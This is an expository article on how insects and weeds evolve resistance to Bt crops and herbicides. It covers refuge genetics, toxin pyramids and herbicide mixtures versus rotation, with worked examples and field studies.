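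The main use of this strategy is in crops that make their own insecticide, a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). When a caterpillar or beetle larva eats the protein, the protein binds to receptors in the gut lining and opens pores, and the gut cells swell and burst. People lack these receptors. Growers had sprayed Bt proteins for decades before seed companies began selling corn and cotton with the bacterial genes in 1996. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* reports that farmers planted over a billion hectares of Bt crops between 1996 and 2019. Insects usually become resistant through mutations that change a receptor so the protein no longer binds well.

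In the high-dose/refuge strategy, Bt plants make enough toxin to kill carriers, the insects with one copy of a resistance gene, and farmers grow non-Bt plants nearby as a refuge. The few fully resistant insects that survive on the Bt crop mostly mate with susceptible insects from the refuge. Their offspring are carriers, which die if they feed on the Bt crop.

### The genetics of a refuge

Suppose 1 in 1,000 copies of a gene is the resistant version, the refuge covers 5% of the land, and insects mate at random. Every insect survives in the refuge. On the Bt crop, insects with two resistant copies survive and all susceptible insects die. Of a million newly hatched larvae, 1 has two resistant copies, 1,998 have one and 998,001 have none.

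If resistance is recessive, carriers die on the Bt crop. The survivors are the one fully resistant insect and the 5% of the others that hatched in the refuge (about 100 carriers and 49,900 susceptible insects). About 101.9 of their 100,000 copies of the gene are resistant, so the frequency of resistant copies rises from 0.1% to 0.1019%, a relative increase of 1.9%.

If resistance is dominant, one copy protects fully, so all 1,998 carriers survive as well. The survivors then have 2,000 resistant copies among about 103,800 copies of the gene, and the frequency of resistant copies rises about 19-fold, to 1.93%.

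An asexual replicator fares even better. If 1 in 1,000 individuals belongs to a resistant clone, all 1,000 resistant individuals survive, along with 49,950 susceptible individuals from the refuge. The clone's share rises about 20-fold, to 1.96%, and all its offspring are resistant because it doesn't mate with susceptible individuals.

The table extends the example over later generations and adds two cases in which a few carriers survive on the Bt crop.

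| Inheritance | Carriers that survive on the Bt crop | Frequency after one generation | Generations to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recessive | None | 0.1019% | 59 |
| Nearly recessive | 1% | 0.121% | 18 |
| Nearly recessive | 5% | 0.196% | 8 |
| Dominant | All | 1.93% | 3 |
| Asexual clone | Not applicable | 1.96% | 3 |

A small refuge works only if the pest reproduces sexually and its resistance is almost completely recessive. Otherwise, a refuge slows resistance only by sparing part of the population from selection, and it has to be large to have much effect. Even if half the land were refuge, a resistant clone would roughly double its share of the population in each early generation.

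The strategy also requires that resistant insects mate with insects from the refuge. Campagne, Smouse and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of violated high-dose refuge assumptions on evolution of Bt resistance*, use the same kind of model to show that non-random mating can do as much harm as surviving carriers. They write the combined departure from the ideal as

ε = F + h − F·h.

The parameter h measures dominance, from 0 if carriers of one copy of the resistance gene die as readily as susceptible insects to 1 if they survive as well as fully resistant ones. F measures the excess of matings between similar insects. If both are 0.05, keeping the gene's frequency below 10% for 40 generations can require a refuge of more than 40%. Field researchers may be unable to detect values this small.

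A fitness cost can help slow resistance, but mainly if it affects carriers. In the recessive example, a 2% disadvantage for carriers in the refuge would turn the 1.9% rise into a slight fall. Campagne and colleagues suggest that a typical cost is about 25% but recessive, so at first it affects only the very rare insects with two copies.

A refuge's location matters for more than mating. Ives, Glaum and colleagues (2011), in *The evolution of resistance to two-toxin pyramid transgenic crops*, simulated insects moving across a grid of Bt and refuge fields. Females that stayed in the refuge kept their offspring away from the toxin. Males that stayed in Bt fields competed for mates with many more males arriving from refuges. In these simulations, both effects often had more influence on how quickly resistance evolved than departures from random mating did.

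### How high a dose is needed

The same resistance gene can be dominant at one dose and recessive at another. *Effectiveness of the High Dose/Refuge Strategy for Managing Pest Resistance* (Gryspeirt and Grégoire, 2012) reports the dominance of resistance, h, in pink bollworm, a cotton pest, exposed to the toxin Cry1Ac. At a concentration that killed half of susceptible insects, h was 0.53. It fell to 0.23 at a concentration that killed 93% of them and to zero at one that killed them all.

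The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts a Bt crop as high-dose if it kills at least 99.99% of susceptible insects. If more of them survive, the plant is unlikely to kill nearly all carriers. Researchers can also measure h directly by crossing resistant and susceptible insects and raising the offspring on Bt plants. Tabashnik and Carrière (2017) require h to be below 0.05. Even that limit is lenient if the refuge is small. In the example above, the resistance gene passes a frequency of 50% in only eight generations when 5% of carriers survive. With a refuge of 25%, the gene's frequency would initially rise by about 15% a generation instead of nearly doubling.

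### The global record

Before farmers planted Bt crops widely, some models predicted resistance in as little as three years. Tabashnik and Carrière compared such predictions with two decades of monitoring data. They counted each combination of one pest, one toxin and one country as a case, and called resistance "practical" if more than half the insects in a population were resistant and the crop gave less protection in the field.

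Of the 36 cases, 16 showed practical resistance, which researchers first detected an average of 5.2 years after planting began. Another 17 showed no loss of susceptibility, 11 of them after at least ten years, and the remaining 3 showed early signs of resistance. Among cases with suitable data, the crop met the high-dose standard in 9 of the 13 without resistance and in none of the 17 with practical resistance or early signs of it.

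This strongly supports the high-dose rule, although the cases are not fully independent. Four of the 16 involve a single beetle, the western corn rootworm, on American corn, and resistance to one toxin helped it resist others. Some pests that are still susceptible may become resistant.

Cases of practical resistance rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020, and *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (2025) reports at least 31. Much of the early increase reflected wider planting. New cases appeared at about the same rate in 2006–2016 as in the previous decade, relative to the average area of Bt crops.

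Large refuges can compensate for a dose that is too low. Cry1Ac cotton does not reliably kill carriers of resistance in *Helicoverpa armigera*, a major cotton pest in Australia. Australian rules therefore required a refuge of at least 70% from 1996 to 2003, and the pest stayed susceptible. The United States required as little as 4%, and a related species, *Helicoverpa zea*, had become resistant by 2002. If resistance were fully dominant, the frequency of a rare resistance gene would rise about 1.4-fold per generation with a 70% refuge and 25-fold with a 4% refuge.

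The real difference was smaller because *H. zea* also feeds on many other plants. Tabashnik and Carrière cite an estimate that these plants brought its effective refuge to 39% in Arkansas and Mississippi. The equivalent estimate for *H. armigera* was 56% in northern China, where small cotton fields lie among other crops. After 16 years of Cry1Ac cotton there, no sampled population had more than 11.3% resistant insects.

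### Pink bollworm in Arizona, India and China

The pink bollworm, whose caterpillars feed inside cotton bolls, allows a closer comparison because the same species was exposed to the same toxin in several countries. In the presentation *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*, Tabashnik rates the risk of resistance in Arizona as high. The insect feeds mainly on cotton, has five generations a year and had already evolved resistance in laboratory experiments.

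Arizona nevertheless had no practical resistance. According to *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*, growers met the refuge requirement in 70–100% of Bt cotton fields, depending on the region, and resistance was fully recessive. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* reports that non-Bt cotton covered more than 25% of the state's cotton area every year from 1996 to 2005. A refuge of that size would cut the 1.9% rise in the example to 0.3%.

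Growers then tried to eliminate the pest, which changed the purpose of the refuge. In an example using the model of Ives and colleagues, each female has 50 offspring, half of them female, and susceptible insects survive only in the refuge. Ignoring crowding, the susceptible population changes each generation by a factor of 25 times the refuge's share of the land, so it shrinks if that share is below 4%. But resistance also evolves much faster below that share, so removing the refuge is a gamble on eliminating the pest before it adapts.

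Arizona reduced the risk by releasing 11.4 billion sterile moths between 2006 and 2014. A resistant moth that mates with a sterile one leaves no offspring, so sterile moths can replace the refuge without adding to the pest population. From 2010 to 2018, inspectors found no pink bollworm larvae in 86,413 non-Bt cotton bolls. The US Department of Agriculture declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton in 2018.

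In India, farmers largely ignored a rule calling for a 20% refuge. Cry1Ac cotton went on sale in 2002, and insects sampled six years later showed practical resistance. Cotton that made both Cry1Ac and a second toxin, Cry2Ab, followed in 2006, and resistance to Cry2Ab appeared after eight years. Scarce refuges probably contributed to both failures. Farmers also grew the one-toxin and two-toxin cottons side by side for years, which can speed up resistance to the second toxin.

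In China's Yangtze River valley, resistance to Cry1Ac rose at first, when refuges were scarce. Farmers then began planting second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and non-Bt cotton, apparently because it was more profitable. The first generation of such a cross has one copy of the Bt gene, so a quarter of the second generation has none. These non-Bt plants formed a 25% refuge scattered through each field. In 11 years of data from six provinces, resistance stopped rising and in places declined, although the Bt plants still made only one toxin.

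India's farmers have few legal options left against resistant bollworms. Jha (2026), in *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed*, describes rising demand in Rajasthan for illegal seed sold as "BG-III" to fight the pest. The name suggests Bollgard 3, a cotton that adds a third toxin, Vip3Aa. Tabashnik and Carrière report that Vip3Aa has little effect on pink bollworm, so the seed may not solve the problem.

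### Why farmers do not plant refuges

Refuges create a free-rider problem. A farmer who plants one may lose part of the crop to insects, while everyone in the region benefits from slower resistance. Suppose 100 equal farms each keep a 5% refuge. If one farmer plants only Bt seed, the regional refuge shrinks from 5% to 4.95%, and the recessive resistance gene in the example rises by 1.92% a generation instead of 1.90%. That farmer protects the whole farm and loses almost nothing, but if every farmer does the same, the refuge disappears.

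A refuge does not always cost the farmer money. Non-Bt seed is cheaper, and widespread Bt corn reduced the European corn borer so much across parts of the United States that neighbouring non-Bt fields suffered less damage too. Tabashnik and Carrière cite an estimate that planting non-Bt corn brought American growers $4.3 billion in short-term benefits.

Farmers may even plant more Bt corn than is profitable for them. *Too much of a good thing* (2025) analysed 12 years of field trials and farm surveys from ten American states. As farmers planted more Bt corn, the number of rootworms fell, but the corn protected less well against them. Farmers tended to plant too much of it, which led to substantial economic losses.

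Limited choice of seed is part of the reason. Food Online (2025) reports that seed companies usually bundle Bt genes with other traits that farmers want, such as high yield and drought resistance. A farmer willing to plant a refuge may therefore have to use a less desirable variety for it. Selling the same varieties without Bt genes would solve this problem, whereas enforcing the refuge rule would not.

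### Seed mixtures

Since 2010, American seed companies have also sold bags that mix Bt and non-Bt corn seed. This "refuge in a bag" solves the compliance problem, because a farmer who plants the seed also plants the refuge. The drawback is that larvae can crawl from one plant to another.

If 10% of the plants are non-Bt and half the larvae move once, to a random plant, only 5.5% of larvae avoid the toxin completely, so the refuge is effectively little more than half its apparent size. Movement from Bt to non-Bt plants can also make resistance less recessive, because a carrier may survive a short exposure to the toxin and finish growing on a non-Bt plant, while a susceptible larva dies before it can move. In simulations by Ives and colleagues, adding more non-Bt plants to a mixture could even speed up resistance when larvae moved often.

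Corn has a further complication, because pollen from Bt plants fertilises the ears of nearby non-Bt plants. An ear in the refuge then contains a mix of toxic and harmless kernels, so insects that eat them receive uneven doses.

How much these effects matter depends on the pest. *Can pyramids and seed mixtures delay resistance to Bt crops?* (Carrière, Fabrick and Tabashnik, 2016) reviews experiments with one-toxin plants. Mixing made resistance more dominant in *H. zea*, which is not very sensitive to Cry1Ac, but apparently not in pink bollworm or diamondback moth, which are very sensitive to it. This may help explain why China's accidental mixture worked.

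For rootworms, a mixture of Bt and non-Bt plants also brings mating closer to random than a separate refuge does. The adults often do not travel far, and males emerge before females, so insects from separate fields may seldom mate with each other.

### Two toxins in one plant

Most newer Bt crops are pyramids, which make two or more toxins against the same pest. Suppose the crop in the worked example also makes a second toxin, and a separate recessive gene, also at a frequency of 1 in 1,000, gives resistance to it. Only insects with two copies of both resistance genes, about one in a trillion, can survive on the crop. The frequency of each gene then rises by about 0.0000019% a generation instead of 1.9%.

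This benefit arises mainly because the second toxin kills insects that would have survived the first, which is the redundancy condition again. The rarity of doubly resistant insects matters less. Ives and colleagues simulated a one-toxin crop and reduced the starting frequency of the resistance gene to one in a million, making fully resistant insects as rare as in their simulated pyramid. This delayed failure only slightly. Making carriers die as reliably as they did on the pyramid delayed failure longer than the pyramid did.

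Carrière and colleagues call this effect redundant killing. They estimate that pyramids work best if each toxin alone kills at least 95% of susceptible insects, so that two independent toxins together kill at least 99.75%. Only half of the 18 observations they reviewed reached that figure.

If insects already resist one of the toxins, most of the benefit disappears. When half the copies of the first gene in the example are resistant, resistance at the second gene rises by about 0.5% a generation. Once the first toxin has failed completely, it rises by 1.9%, as it would on a one-toxin crop. Selling one-toxin and two-toxin varieties together is also risky, because the one-toxin plants make stepwise resistance more likely.

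Australia avoided this problem by replacing its Cry1Ac cotton in a single season with a pyramid of Cry1Ac and Cry2Ab, while its pests were susceptible to both toxins. Although the required refuge fell to 10%, fewer than 1% of insects resisted either toxin more than a decade later. In the United States, the change took eight years and began after *H. zea* had become resistant to Cry1Ac. Within three years, more than half the insects in some populations also resisted Cry2Ab.

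Both countries later added Vip3Aa. In Australia, the two older toxins were still effective against the pests, but against many American populations of *H. zea*, Vip3Aa acts almost alone, and Tabashnik's presentation lists an early warning of resistance to it. Australia also faces some risk, because 3.4% of the relevant gene copies in *H. armigera* already gave resistance to Vip3Aa before farmers there had grown any crops containing it.

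Cross-resistance can weaken a pyramid even when both toxins are new. Carrière and colleagues examined 80 comparisons in which insects selected for resistance to one toxin were tested against another used in pyramids. In 75 of them, the selected insects were also less sensitive to the second toxin. The effect was often small and would make little difference to a pest that both toxins kill easily. But when the usual dose is barely enough to kill a pest, even a small loss of sensitivity lets more insects survive.

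A single toxin can sometimes kill an insect in more than one way. The University of Arizona's *Nature's plan for delaying pest resistance deciphered* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers disabled gut receptors in the Asian corn borer. Cry1Ab killed the caterpillars through either of two pathways, so both had to fail before the insect became resistant. Cry1Fa used only one of the two. If the toxins work the same way in the European corn borer, this could explain why in Canada it became resistant to Cry1Fa corn after 12 years but not to Cry1Ab corn after 21. However, because the toxins share a pathway, growing Cry1Fa corn could select for insects in which Cry1Ab has only one pathway left.

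### Rootworms and the failure of successive toxins

The western corn rootworm has been much harder to manage. Its larvae eat corn roots, and the pest costs American farmers up to $2 billion a year in control measures and lost yield. In *Applying a computer model to evaluate the evolution of resistance*, McCulloch and Gassmann (2024) collected field measurements showing that about 10% of susceptible rootworms survive on corn that makes the toxin Cry3Bb. The EPA's high-dose standard allows 0.01%. Resistance to Cry3Bb is not recessive, with an average dominance (h) of about 0.37. It was also probably common before farmers planted the crop. The best available estimate of its starting frequency is 20%, whereas models often assume 0.1%.

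Cry3Bb corn went on sale in 2003, and researchers found resistant rootworms in Iowa in 2009. In *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*, Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues (2011) traced the rootworm damage to fields where farmers had grown this corn for at least three years in a row.

In *Broad-spectrum resistance to Bacillus thuringiensis toxins by western corn rootworm*, Jakka, Shrestha and Gassmann (2016) found that populations resistant to Cry3Bb also resisted two of the other three rootworm toxins, mCry3A and eCry3.1Ab, which have similar structures. Some field populations were resistant to eCry3.1Ab before any farmer had planted corn that made it.

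The fourth toxin, Gpp34/Tpp35Ab, has a different structure and was still effective. When Cry3Bb failed, many farmers planted a pyramid that combined the two toxins. Researchers found resistance to Gpp34/Tpp35Ab from 2013, a result similar to that of adding one new drug to a failing tuberculosis regimen. The pooled analysis in *Sequential evolution of resistance by western corn rootworm* confirms that resistance to Cry3Bb came first.

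When 80% of the relevant gene copies in McCulloch and Gassmann's model already gave resistance to Cry3Bb, the pyramid lasted about as long as corn with only the other toxin. Delaying resistance for 20 generations (20 years in this species) required refuges of 46–66%, depending on how common Cry3Bb resistance was at the start. With the legal minimum refuge for pyramids, 5%, even a pyramid of two toxins new to rootworms would probably have lasted no more than five years.

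### Adding RNA interference

Seed companies have since added a trait to rootworm corn, DvSnf7, that works by RNA interference. The plant makes double-stranded RNA matching part of a gene that rootworm cells need for sorting proteins, and when a rootworm eats the RNA, that gene becomes less active. Because this mechanism is so different from that of Bt toxins, Bt resistance should offer little protection against it. In one laboratory comparison, Bt-resistant rootworms needed 2.7 times the usual concentration of the RNA for the same effect, a small difference compared with those typical of Bt resistance.

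In 2017, Tabashnik and Carrière warned that the new trait did not meet the high-dose standard and might not last without larger refuges. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* tests how pyramids of Bt and DvSnf7 have performed in the field. It combines 998 measurements from 12 studies of western and northern corn rootworms, covering 2005 to 2023. Where rootworms resisted the Bt toxins, these pyramids suffered more root damage and more adult beetles emerged.

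The more likely explanation is that DvSnf7 was providing most of the control alone and was not effective enough. Strong cross-resistance does not seem to be the reason. DvSnf7 reduced the number of emerging beetles much more than it reduced root damage, perhaps because larvae keep feeding for a while before they die. Farmers therefore lose yield immediately, and the beetles that emerge have survived a treatment in which only one part was fully active. However, the evidence comes from comparing fields, and places with resistant rootworms may differ in other ways, such as having more rootworms to begin with.

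Conditions favour the evolution of rootworm resistance to DvSnf7 itself, although the pooled study does not show that it has occurred. In models of corn with a 5% refuge, adding RNA interference to Bt delayed resistance by only 1 to 5 years under some realistic conditions. For cotton with a similar combination of traits, the estimated delay was 4 years with a 5% refuge and 14 years with a 50% refuge.

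The researchers recommend larger refuges, pyramids in which every trait is highly effective, and rotation with other crops. Rotation works because rootworms lay most of their eggs in cornfields, and the larvae starve if they hatch among a crop they cannot eat. But rotation also selects for resistance, and rootworms in parts of the United States have evolved it.

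## Weeds: multiple resistance after crops that tolerate several herbicides

Bt crops make their own insecticide, whereas herbicide-tolerant crops carry added genes that protect them from a herbicide, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Each herbicide attacks a particular enzyme or process in the plant, called the herbicide's mode of action. A crop that tolerates two herbicides lets a farmer combine them, but weeds encounter both at once only if the farmer sprays both.

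### Reliance on glyphosate

Glyphosate, on sale since 1974, blocks EPSPS, an enzyme that plants need to make certain amino acids. It kills crops as well as weeds, so farmers could not spray it over a growing crop until 1996, when seed companies introduced soybeans that tolerate it. *Thirty years of glyphosate-resistant crops and weeds* (Alcántara-de la Cruz, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2015 about 90% of American soybeans, cotton and corn tolerated glyphosate. The herbicide was cheap, killed nearly every weed and reduced the need for ploughing, so many farmers used little else. According to *Farming without Glyphosate*, South American farmers often spray tolerant soybean fields at least three to five times a year.

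Monsanto, which discovered that glyphosate kills weeds, expected little resistance to it. Its scientists reasoned that a weed would need several simultaneous changes in EPSPS to become strongly resistant and still have a working enzyme. They were applying the multiplication argument to a single herbicide, and they overlooked that resistance could evolve in steps. The table compares versions of EPSPS from *Amaranthus hybridus*, a pigweed.

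| Changes in the enzyme | Glyphosate needed to halve its activity, relative to normal | Maximum speed, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| One | 26 | 68% |
| Two | 920 | 10% |
| Three | 1,700 | 6% |

In whole plants, the usual first change raises resistance only two- or threefold. That can be enough for a weed to survive if it receives less spray than its neighbours or has grown large before the farmer sprays. Further changes can then accumulate in its descendants. Weeds can also combine different kinds of resistance. In horseweed, one mechanism alone gave sevenfold resistance and another gave ninefold, but together they gave 45-fold resistance.

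One early estimate put the frequency of resistant EPSPS genes at about 1 in 20 million. Even at that frequency, a 100-hectare farm with 100 weed seedlings per square metre has 100 million seedlings, so it would probably contain several resistant ones.

Scientists confirmed the first glyphosate-resistant weed, an Australian ryegrass, in 1996. By September 2025, the International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database listed glyphosate resistance in 62 species and 31 countries. In Brazil, resistant weeds affected about 55% of the land used for grain and cost farmers an estimated $1.34 billion in 2025, not counting lost yield.

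### Crops that tolerate several herbicides

Seed companies responded with "stacked" crops, which tolerate glyphosate and one or more other herbicides, such as dicamba, 2,4-D or glufosinate. Hager (2015), in *Slowing the Evolution of Weed Resistance to Herbicides*, warned that simply switching to these crops was unlikely to be a long-term solution. He expected selection for resistance to the new herbicides to begin in fields that already had glyphosate-resistant weeds.

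Suppose that 1 in 10 million weeds resists 2,4-D, so a farm with 100 million seedlings has 10 such plants. If glyphosate resistance is equally rare and independent, the chance that any of the 10 also resists glyphosate is one in a million. But if 80% of the farm's weeds already resist glyphosate, about 8 of the 10 will survive both herbicides. Patrick Tranel, a weed scientist at the University of Illinois, says in Farmers Hot Line's *Study uses farm data aid slowing evolution herbicide resistant weeds* that a farmer who adds 2,4-D to glyphosate where weeds resist glyphosate is not using two effective modes of action.

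The best time to introduce stacked crops, which tolerate several herbicides, would have been while glyphosate still killed nearly every weed, just as Australia replaced its one-toxin cotton while pests were still susceptible to the toxin. Introducing them later repeated the mistake tuberculosis doctors made when they added one drug to a failing regimen. American farmers also used as much glyphosate in 2019 as in 2011, so stacked crops did not reduce the selection for resistance to it.

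### Dicamba's legal status

Dicamba evaporates easily and can drift for miles, damaging other crops and trees (Bauer, 2026, *A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees*). In 2020 and again in 2024, federal courts struck down its approval for spraying over growing crops. According to Agri-Pulse's *EPA approves over-the-top use of dicamba for two years*, 2025 was the first year since 2017 that American farmers did not use it this way.

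On February 6, 2026, the EPA approved three dicamba products for spraying over dicamba-tolerant soybeans and cotton in the 2026 and 2027 growing seasons. Farmers may spray the crop at most twice a year, and EPA (2026) describes the new annual limit as half the previous one. The rules also require buffers and restrict spraying based on temperature and wind. The National Agricultural Law Center notes that this was the fourth approval since 2016 and that opponents had already challenged it in court. In September, an environmental group filed a separate lawsuit seeking records of the role former industry lobbyists played in the decision, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued for Records Detailing Role of Former Industry Lobbyists* (2026).

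These reversals make it hard to plan combinations several years ahead. A farmer who relies on dicamba to protect another herbicide may lose access to dicamba because of a court ruling, before any weed resists it.

### How waterhemp accumulated resistances

Waterhemp, a tall relative of *A. hybridus*, is among the worst weeds in the American Midwest. Farmers have used several groups of herbicides against it. ALS, PPO and HPPD inhibitors each block the enzyme they are named after. Atrazine blocks photosynthesis, and glufosinate blocks an enzyme that plants need to process nitrogen. Dicamba and 2,4-D imitate plant growth hormones, so they count as one mode of action.

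The first American weed population known to resist three modes of action was waterhemp. *A waterhemp (Amaranthus tuberculatus) biotype with multiple resistance* reports that individual plants survived a mixture of an ALS inhibitor, a PPO inhibitor and atrazine. Glyphosate still worked on them, which helps explain why farmers came to depend on it.

By 2012, it often did not. Schultz, Chatham and colleagues (2015), in *Distribution of Herbicide Resistances and Molecular Mechanisms Conferring Resistance in Missouri Waterhemp*, tested 187 waterhemp populations from soybean fields that year. They found resistance to glyphosate, HPPD inhibitors and all three of those groups, but none to 2,4-D. Evans, Strom and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of a waterhemp (Amaranthus tuberculatus) population from Illinois resistant to herbicides*, later found 2,4-D resistance in a population that also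 resisted four other groups.

In December 2025, Missouri became the fourth state to confirm dicamba-resistant waterhemp, according to *MU Weed Science Team Confirms Dicamba-resistant Waterhemp* (2025). The plants were still susceptible to 2,4-D and glufosinate, but the University of Illinois has confirmed glufosinate resistance in three other populations. Waterhemp has therefore evolved resistance to every herbicide that once controlled emerged plants in Illinois corn and soybeans.

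This is the order in which resistances appeared across the species. A single field may have acquired them in a different order, and any one population may not have them all. Heap (2026) charts resistances within one population separately from the total across a species in the *International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database*. Waterhemp as a species resists at least seven modes of action, and Singh, Peters and colleagues (2024) report six-way resistance in *Profile and extent of herbicide-resistant waterhemp (Amaranthus tuberculatus) in Minnesota*.

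### Palmer amaranth in Kansas and Arkansas

Palmer amaranth, a related weed from the deserts of Mexico and the American Southwest, can cut soybean yields by up to 79% if farmers don't control it. Researchers first confirmed glyphosate resistance in a Georgia population in 2004. These plants made more EPSPS rather than a changed form of it. *Confirmation of herbicide resistance mutations Trp574Leu, ΔG210, and EPSPS gene amplification* reports that they had 100 or more copies of the gene, and that five times the usual dose of glyphosate gave only 46% control.

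A Kansas population described earlier already resisted ALS inhibitors, atrazine and HPPD inhibitors. Shyam, Borgato and colleagues (2021) then studied weeds from a field where researchers had grown sorghum for more than 45 years (*Predominance of Metabolic Resistance in a Six-Way-Resistant Palmer Amaranth (Amaranthus palmeri) Population*). They collected ten plants that had survived 2,4-D, grew their offspring in a greenhouse, and sprayed 50 of them with each treatment at its recommended dose. The table gives some of the results.

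| Herbicide | Mode of action | Plants that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Atrazine | Blocks photosynthesis | 100% |
| Mesotrione | HPPD inhibitor | 90% |
| 2,4-D | Imitates growth hormones | 84% |
| Lactofen | PPO inhibitor | 84% |
| Imazethapyr | ALS inhibitor | 60% |
| Glyphosate | EPSPS inhibitor | 28% |
| Glufosinate | Blocks nitrogen processing | 0% |
| Paraquat | Disrupts photosynthesis at another point | 0% |

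Because the parent plants had survived 2,4-D, these percentages may be higher than in the field as a whole. A mixture of atrazine and mesotrione left 42% of plants alive, but a commercial mixture with the same two modes of action left 98%.

As of September 2025, the Kansas population was one of only two in the international database that resisted glyphosate and at least five other modes of action. The other was annual bluegrass from Tennessee, which resisted seven modes in total. Researchers in Arkansas have also described Palmer amaranth that resists seven modes, including that of glufosinate. *Full-season herbicide programs to control a seven-way-resistant Palmer amaranth accession* reports that spraying only after these weeds emerged did not control them. The better programmes also used herbicides that remain active in the soil and kill seedlings as they sprout.

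### Target-site and metabolic resistance

The Kansas weeds resisted some herbicides that farmers had not used repeatedly on that field, and the five-way-resistant Illinois waterhemp came from a field with no record of 2,4-D use. Seeds or pollen from other farms could explain such cases, but weeds can also resist a herbicide that neither they nor their ancestors have encountered.

In target-site resistance, a plant survives because of a change in the enzyme that a herbicide attacks or in the amount of that enzyme. This usually protects against herbicides with one mode of action. In metabolic resistance, the plant breaks down the herbicide before it reaches its target. Many crops survive selective herbicides this way, using two large families of enzymes, cytochrome P450s and glutathione transferases. Weeds have the same enzyme families and can evolve to use them more effectively. An enzyme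 that breaks down one herbicide may also break down others with different modes of action, so metabolic resistance is often a form of cross-resistance.

Shyam and colleagues found no known target-site mutations in the Kansas plants that survived atrazine or two ALS inhibitors. Treating plants with chemicals that block detoxifying enzymes made atrazine, 2,4-D, lactofen and mesotrione significantly more effective, which suggests that the plants had been breaking these herbicides down. The plants that survived glyphosate instead had up to 88 copies of the EPSPS gene.

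In AgWeb's *End of an Era*, Tranel recalls that 15 years earlier almost all the resistance his group saw came from changes at the target site. The shift away from that pattern makes it much harder to choose a combination. In *Recommendations to Manage Herbicide-Resistant Weeds*, Hager (2023) writes that there is no simple way to know which herbicides still work on a given waterhemp population, because its spraying history no longer shows which ones it can survive.

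Herbicide dose may affect which kind of resistance evolves. Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues report that high doses tend to favour target-site resistance, while low doses more often favour other mechanisms, which typically involve many genes with small effects. A low dose lets plants with a few of these genes survive and cross with one another. Spraying late can unintentionally have the effect of a low dose, because some weeds become less sensitive as they mature. Hairy fleabane, a common weed, is six times as sensitive to glyphosate when young as when flowering.

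### Mixtures and rotation on Illinois farms

Weed scientists call a combination a "mixture" because farmers usually mix the herbicides in one spray tank. The best-known comparison of mixtures with rotation is *Managing the evolution of herbicide resistance* (Evans, Tranel and colleagues, 2016). The researchers collected weed, landscape and management data from 105 Illinois grain farms, including more than 500 yearly spraying records, to see what best predicted glyphosate-resistant waterhemp.

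Of 66 factors, management practices best predicted resistance in waterhemp. Resistance was most common where farmers used glyphosate in more than 75% of seasons, used few modes of action each year and changed herbicides annually. Fields that received an average of 2.5 modes of action per spraying were 83 times less likely to develop resistance within four to six years than those that received 1.5. This held only if each herbicide in the mixture worked against waterhemp.

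The study did not assign farmers to different practices, so other differences between farms could account for part of the gap. Some farmers may also have started rotating herbicides because weeds were already surviving, which would make rotation look less effective than it is.

A four-year experiment by Hugh Beckie and Xavier Reboud avoids these problems. According to a summary in Potato Grower, *Is More Really More* (2016), using a herbicide alone in one year increased the production of resistant weed seeds nearly eightfold. Using it every year, but always with another effective herbicide, produced no more resistant seeds than never using it.

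Rotation can still reduce the number of weeds. *Theoretical assessment of persistence and adaptation in weeds with complex life cycles* cites a field experiment in which changing the herbicide mode of action every year cut the density of black-grass by an average of 59% after seven years, compared with using one mode throughout. But in the paper's own model of Johnsongrass, alternating two herbicides did not reduce the risk of target-site resistance. Weeds resistant to one herbicide produced enough offspring in the years it was used to more than make up for their losses in the years it was not.

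### Mixtures and resistance in British black-grass

Black-grass is a major weed of wheat in England. For *Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off*, Comont, Lowe and colleagues (2020) collected its seeds from 132 fields on 71 farms and tested the plants against three herbicides. In 79% of the populations, at least a fifth of the plants survived each herbicide. The researchers then compared the fields' spraying records with target-site mutations, which they found by sequencing genes, and with levels of a detoxifying enzyme, AmGSTF1, which they used as a marker of metabolic resistance.

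Fields where farmers had used more herbicide mixtures had fewer target-site mutations but more AmGSTF1. Resistance to cycloxydim, which target-site mutations alone could explain, was lower in these fields. Resistance to fenoxaprop and mesosulfuron, which involved both mechanisms, did not differ detectably with mixture use.

These are also correlations, but experiments on other species have produced similar results. Comont and colleagues cite one in which a combination of two antibiotics selected for broad resistance in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, while single antibiotics selected for narrow resistance. Comont and colleagues do not conclude that rotation is better than mixtures. AmGSTF1 was also higher where farmers had used a greater variety of herbicides overall, and the statistical evidence for that link was stronger than the evidence for a link with mixtures.

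### How both results can be true

Hager points out that the Illinois study dealt with target-site resistance to glyphosate. Weeds rarely become resistant to glyphosate by breaking it down, and most mechanisms that protect against it don't protect against other herbicides, so a partner herbicide can kill glyphosate-resistant plants. By contrast, black-grass has metabolic resistance to two of the herbicides in the British study.

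An example reproduces both results. Suppose that herbicides A and B each kill 98% of susceptible weeds, and that every surviving weed leaves 20 seedlings the next year. A target-site mutation gives complete protection against A but none against B. Metabolic resistance lets half the plants that have it survive each herbicide, so a quarter survive both. The table shows the factor by which each kind of weed multiplies over two years, ignoring crowding and buried seeds.

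| Weed | A every year | A and B in alternate years | A and B together every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.00006 |
| Target-site resistance to A | 400 | 8 | 0.16 |
| Metabolic resistance | 100 | 100 | 25 |

If A is the only herbicide, target-site resistance spreads fastest. Rotation slows it but doesn't stop it, while the mixture makes it decline, as the redundancy condition requires. Metabolic resistance grows under all three strategies. It grows most slowly under the mixture, but it becomes the main kind in the field because target-site resistance declines there. In a survey, fields where mixtures were used more would then have fewer target-site mutations and more metabolic resistance.

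In this example the mixture is still the best of the three strategies, but it only delays resistance. Evans, Tranel and colleagues likewise concluded that mixing herbicides may delay resistance but is unlikely to prevent it. The length of the delay depends on whether the same enzymes can break down the herbicides in the mixture, and researchers do not yet know enough about those enzymes to predict this reliably.

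### Seed banks and movement between farms

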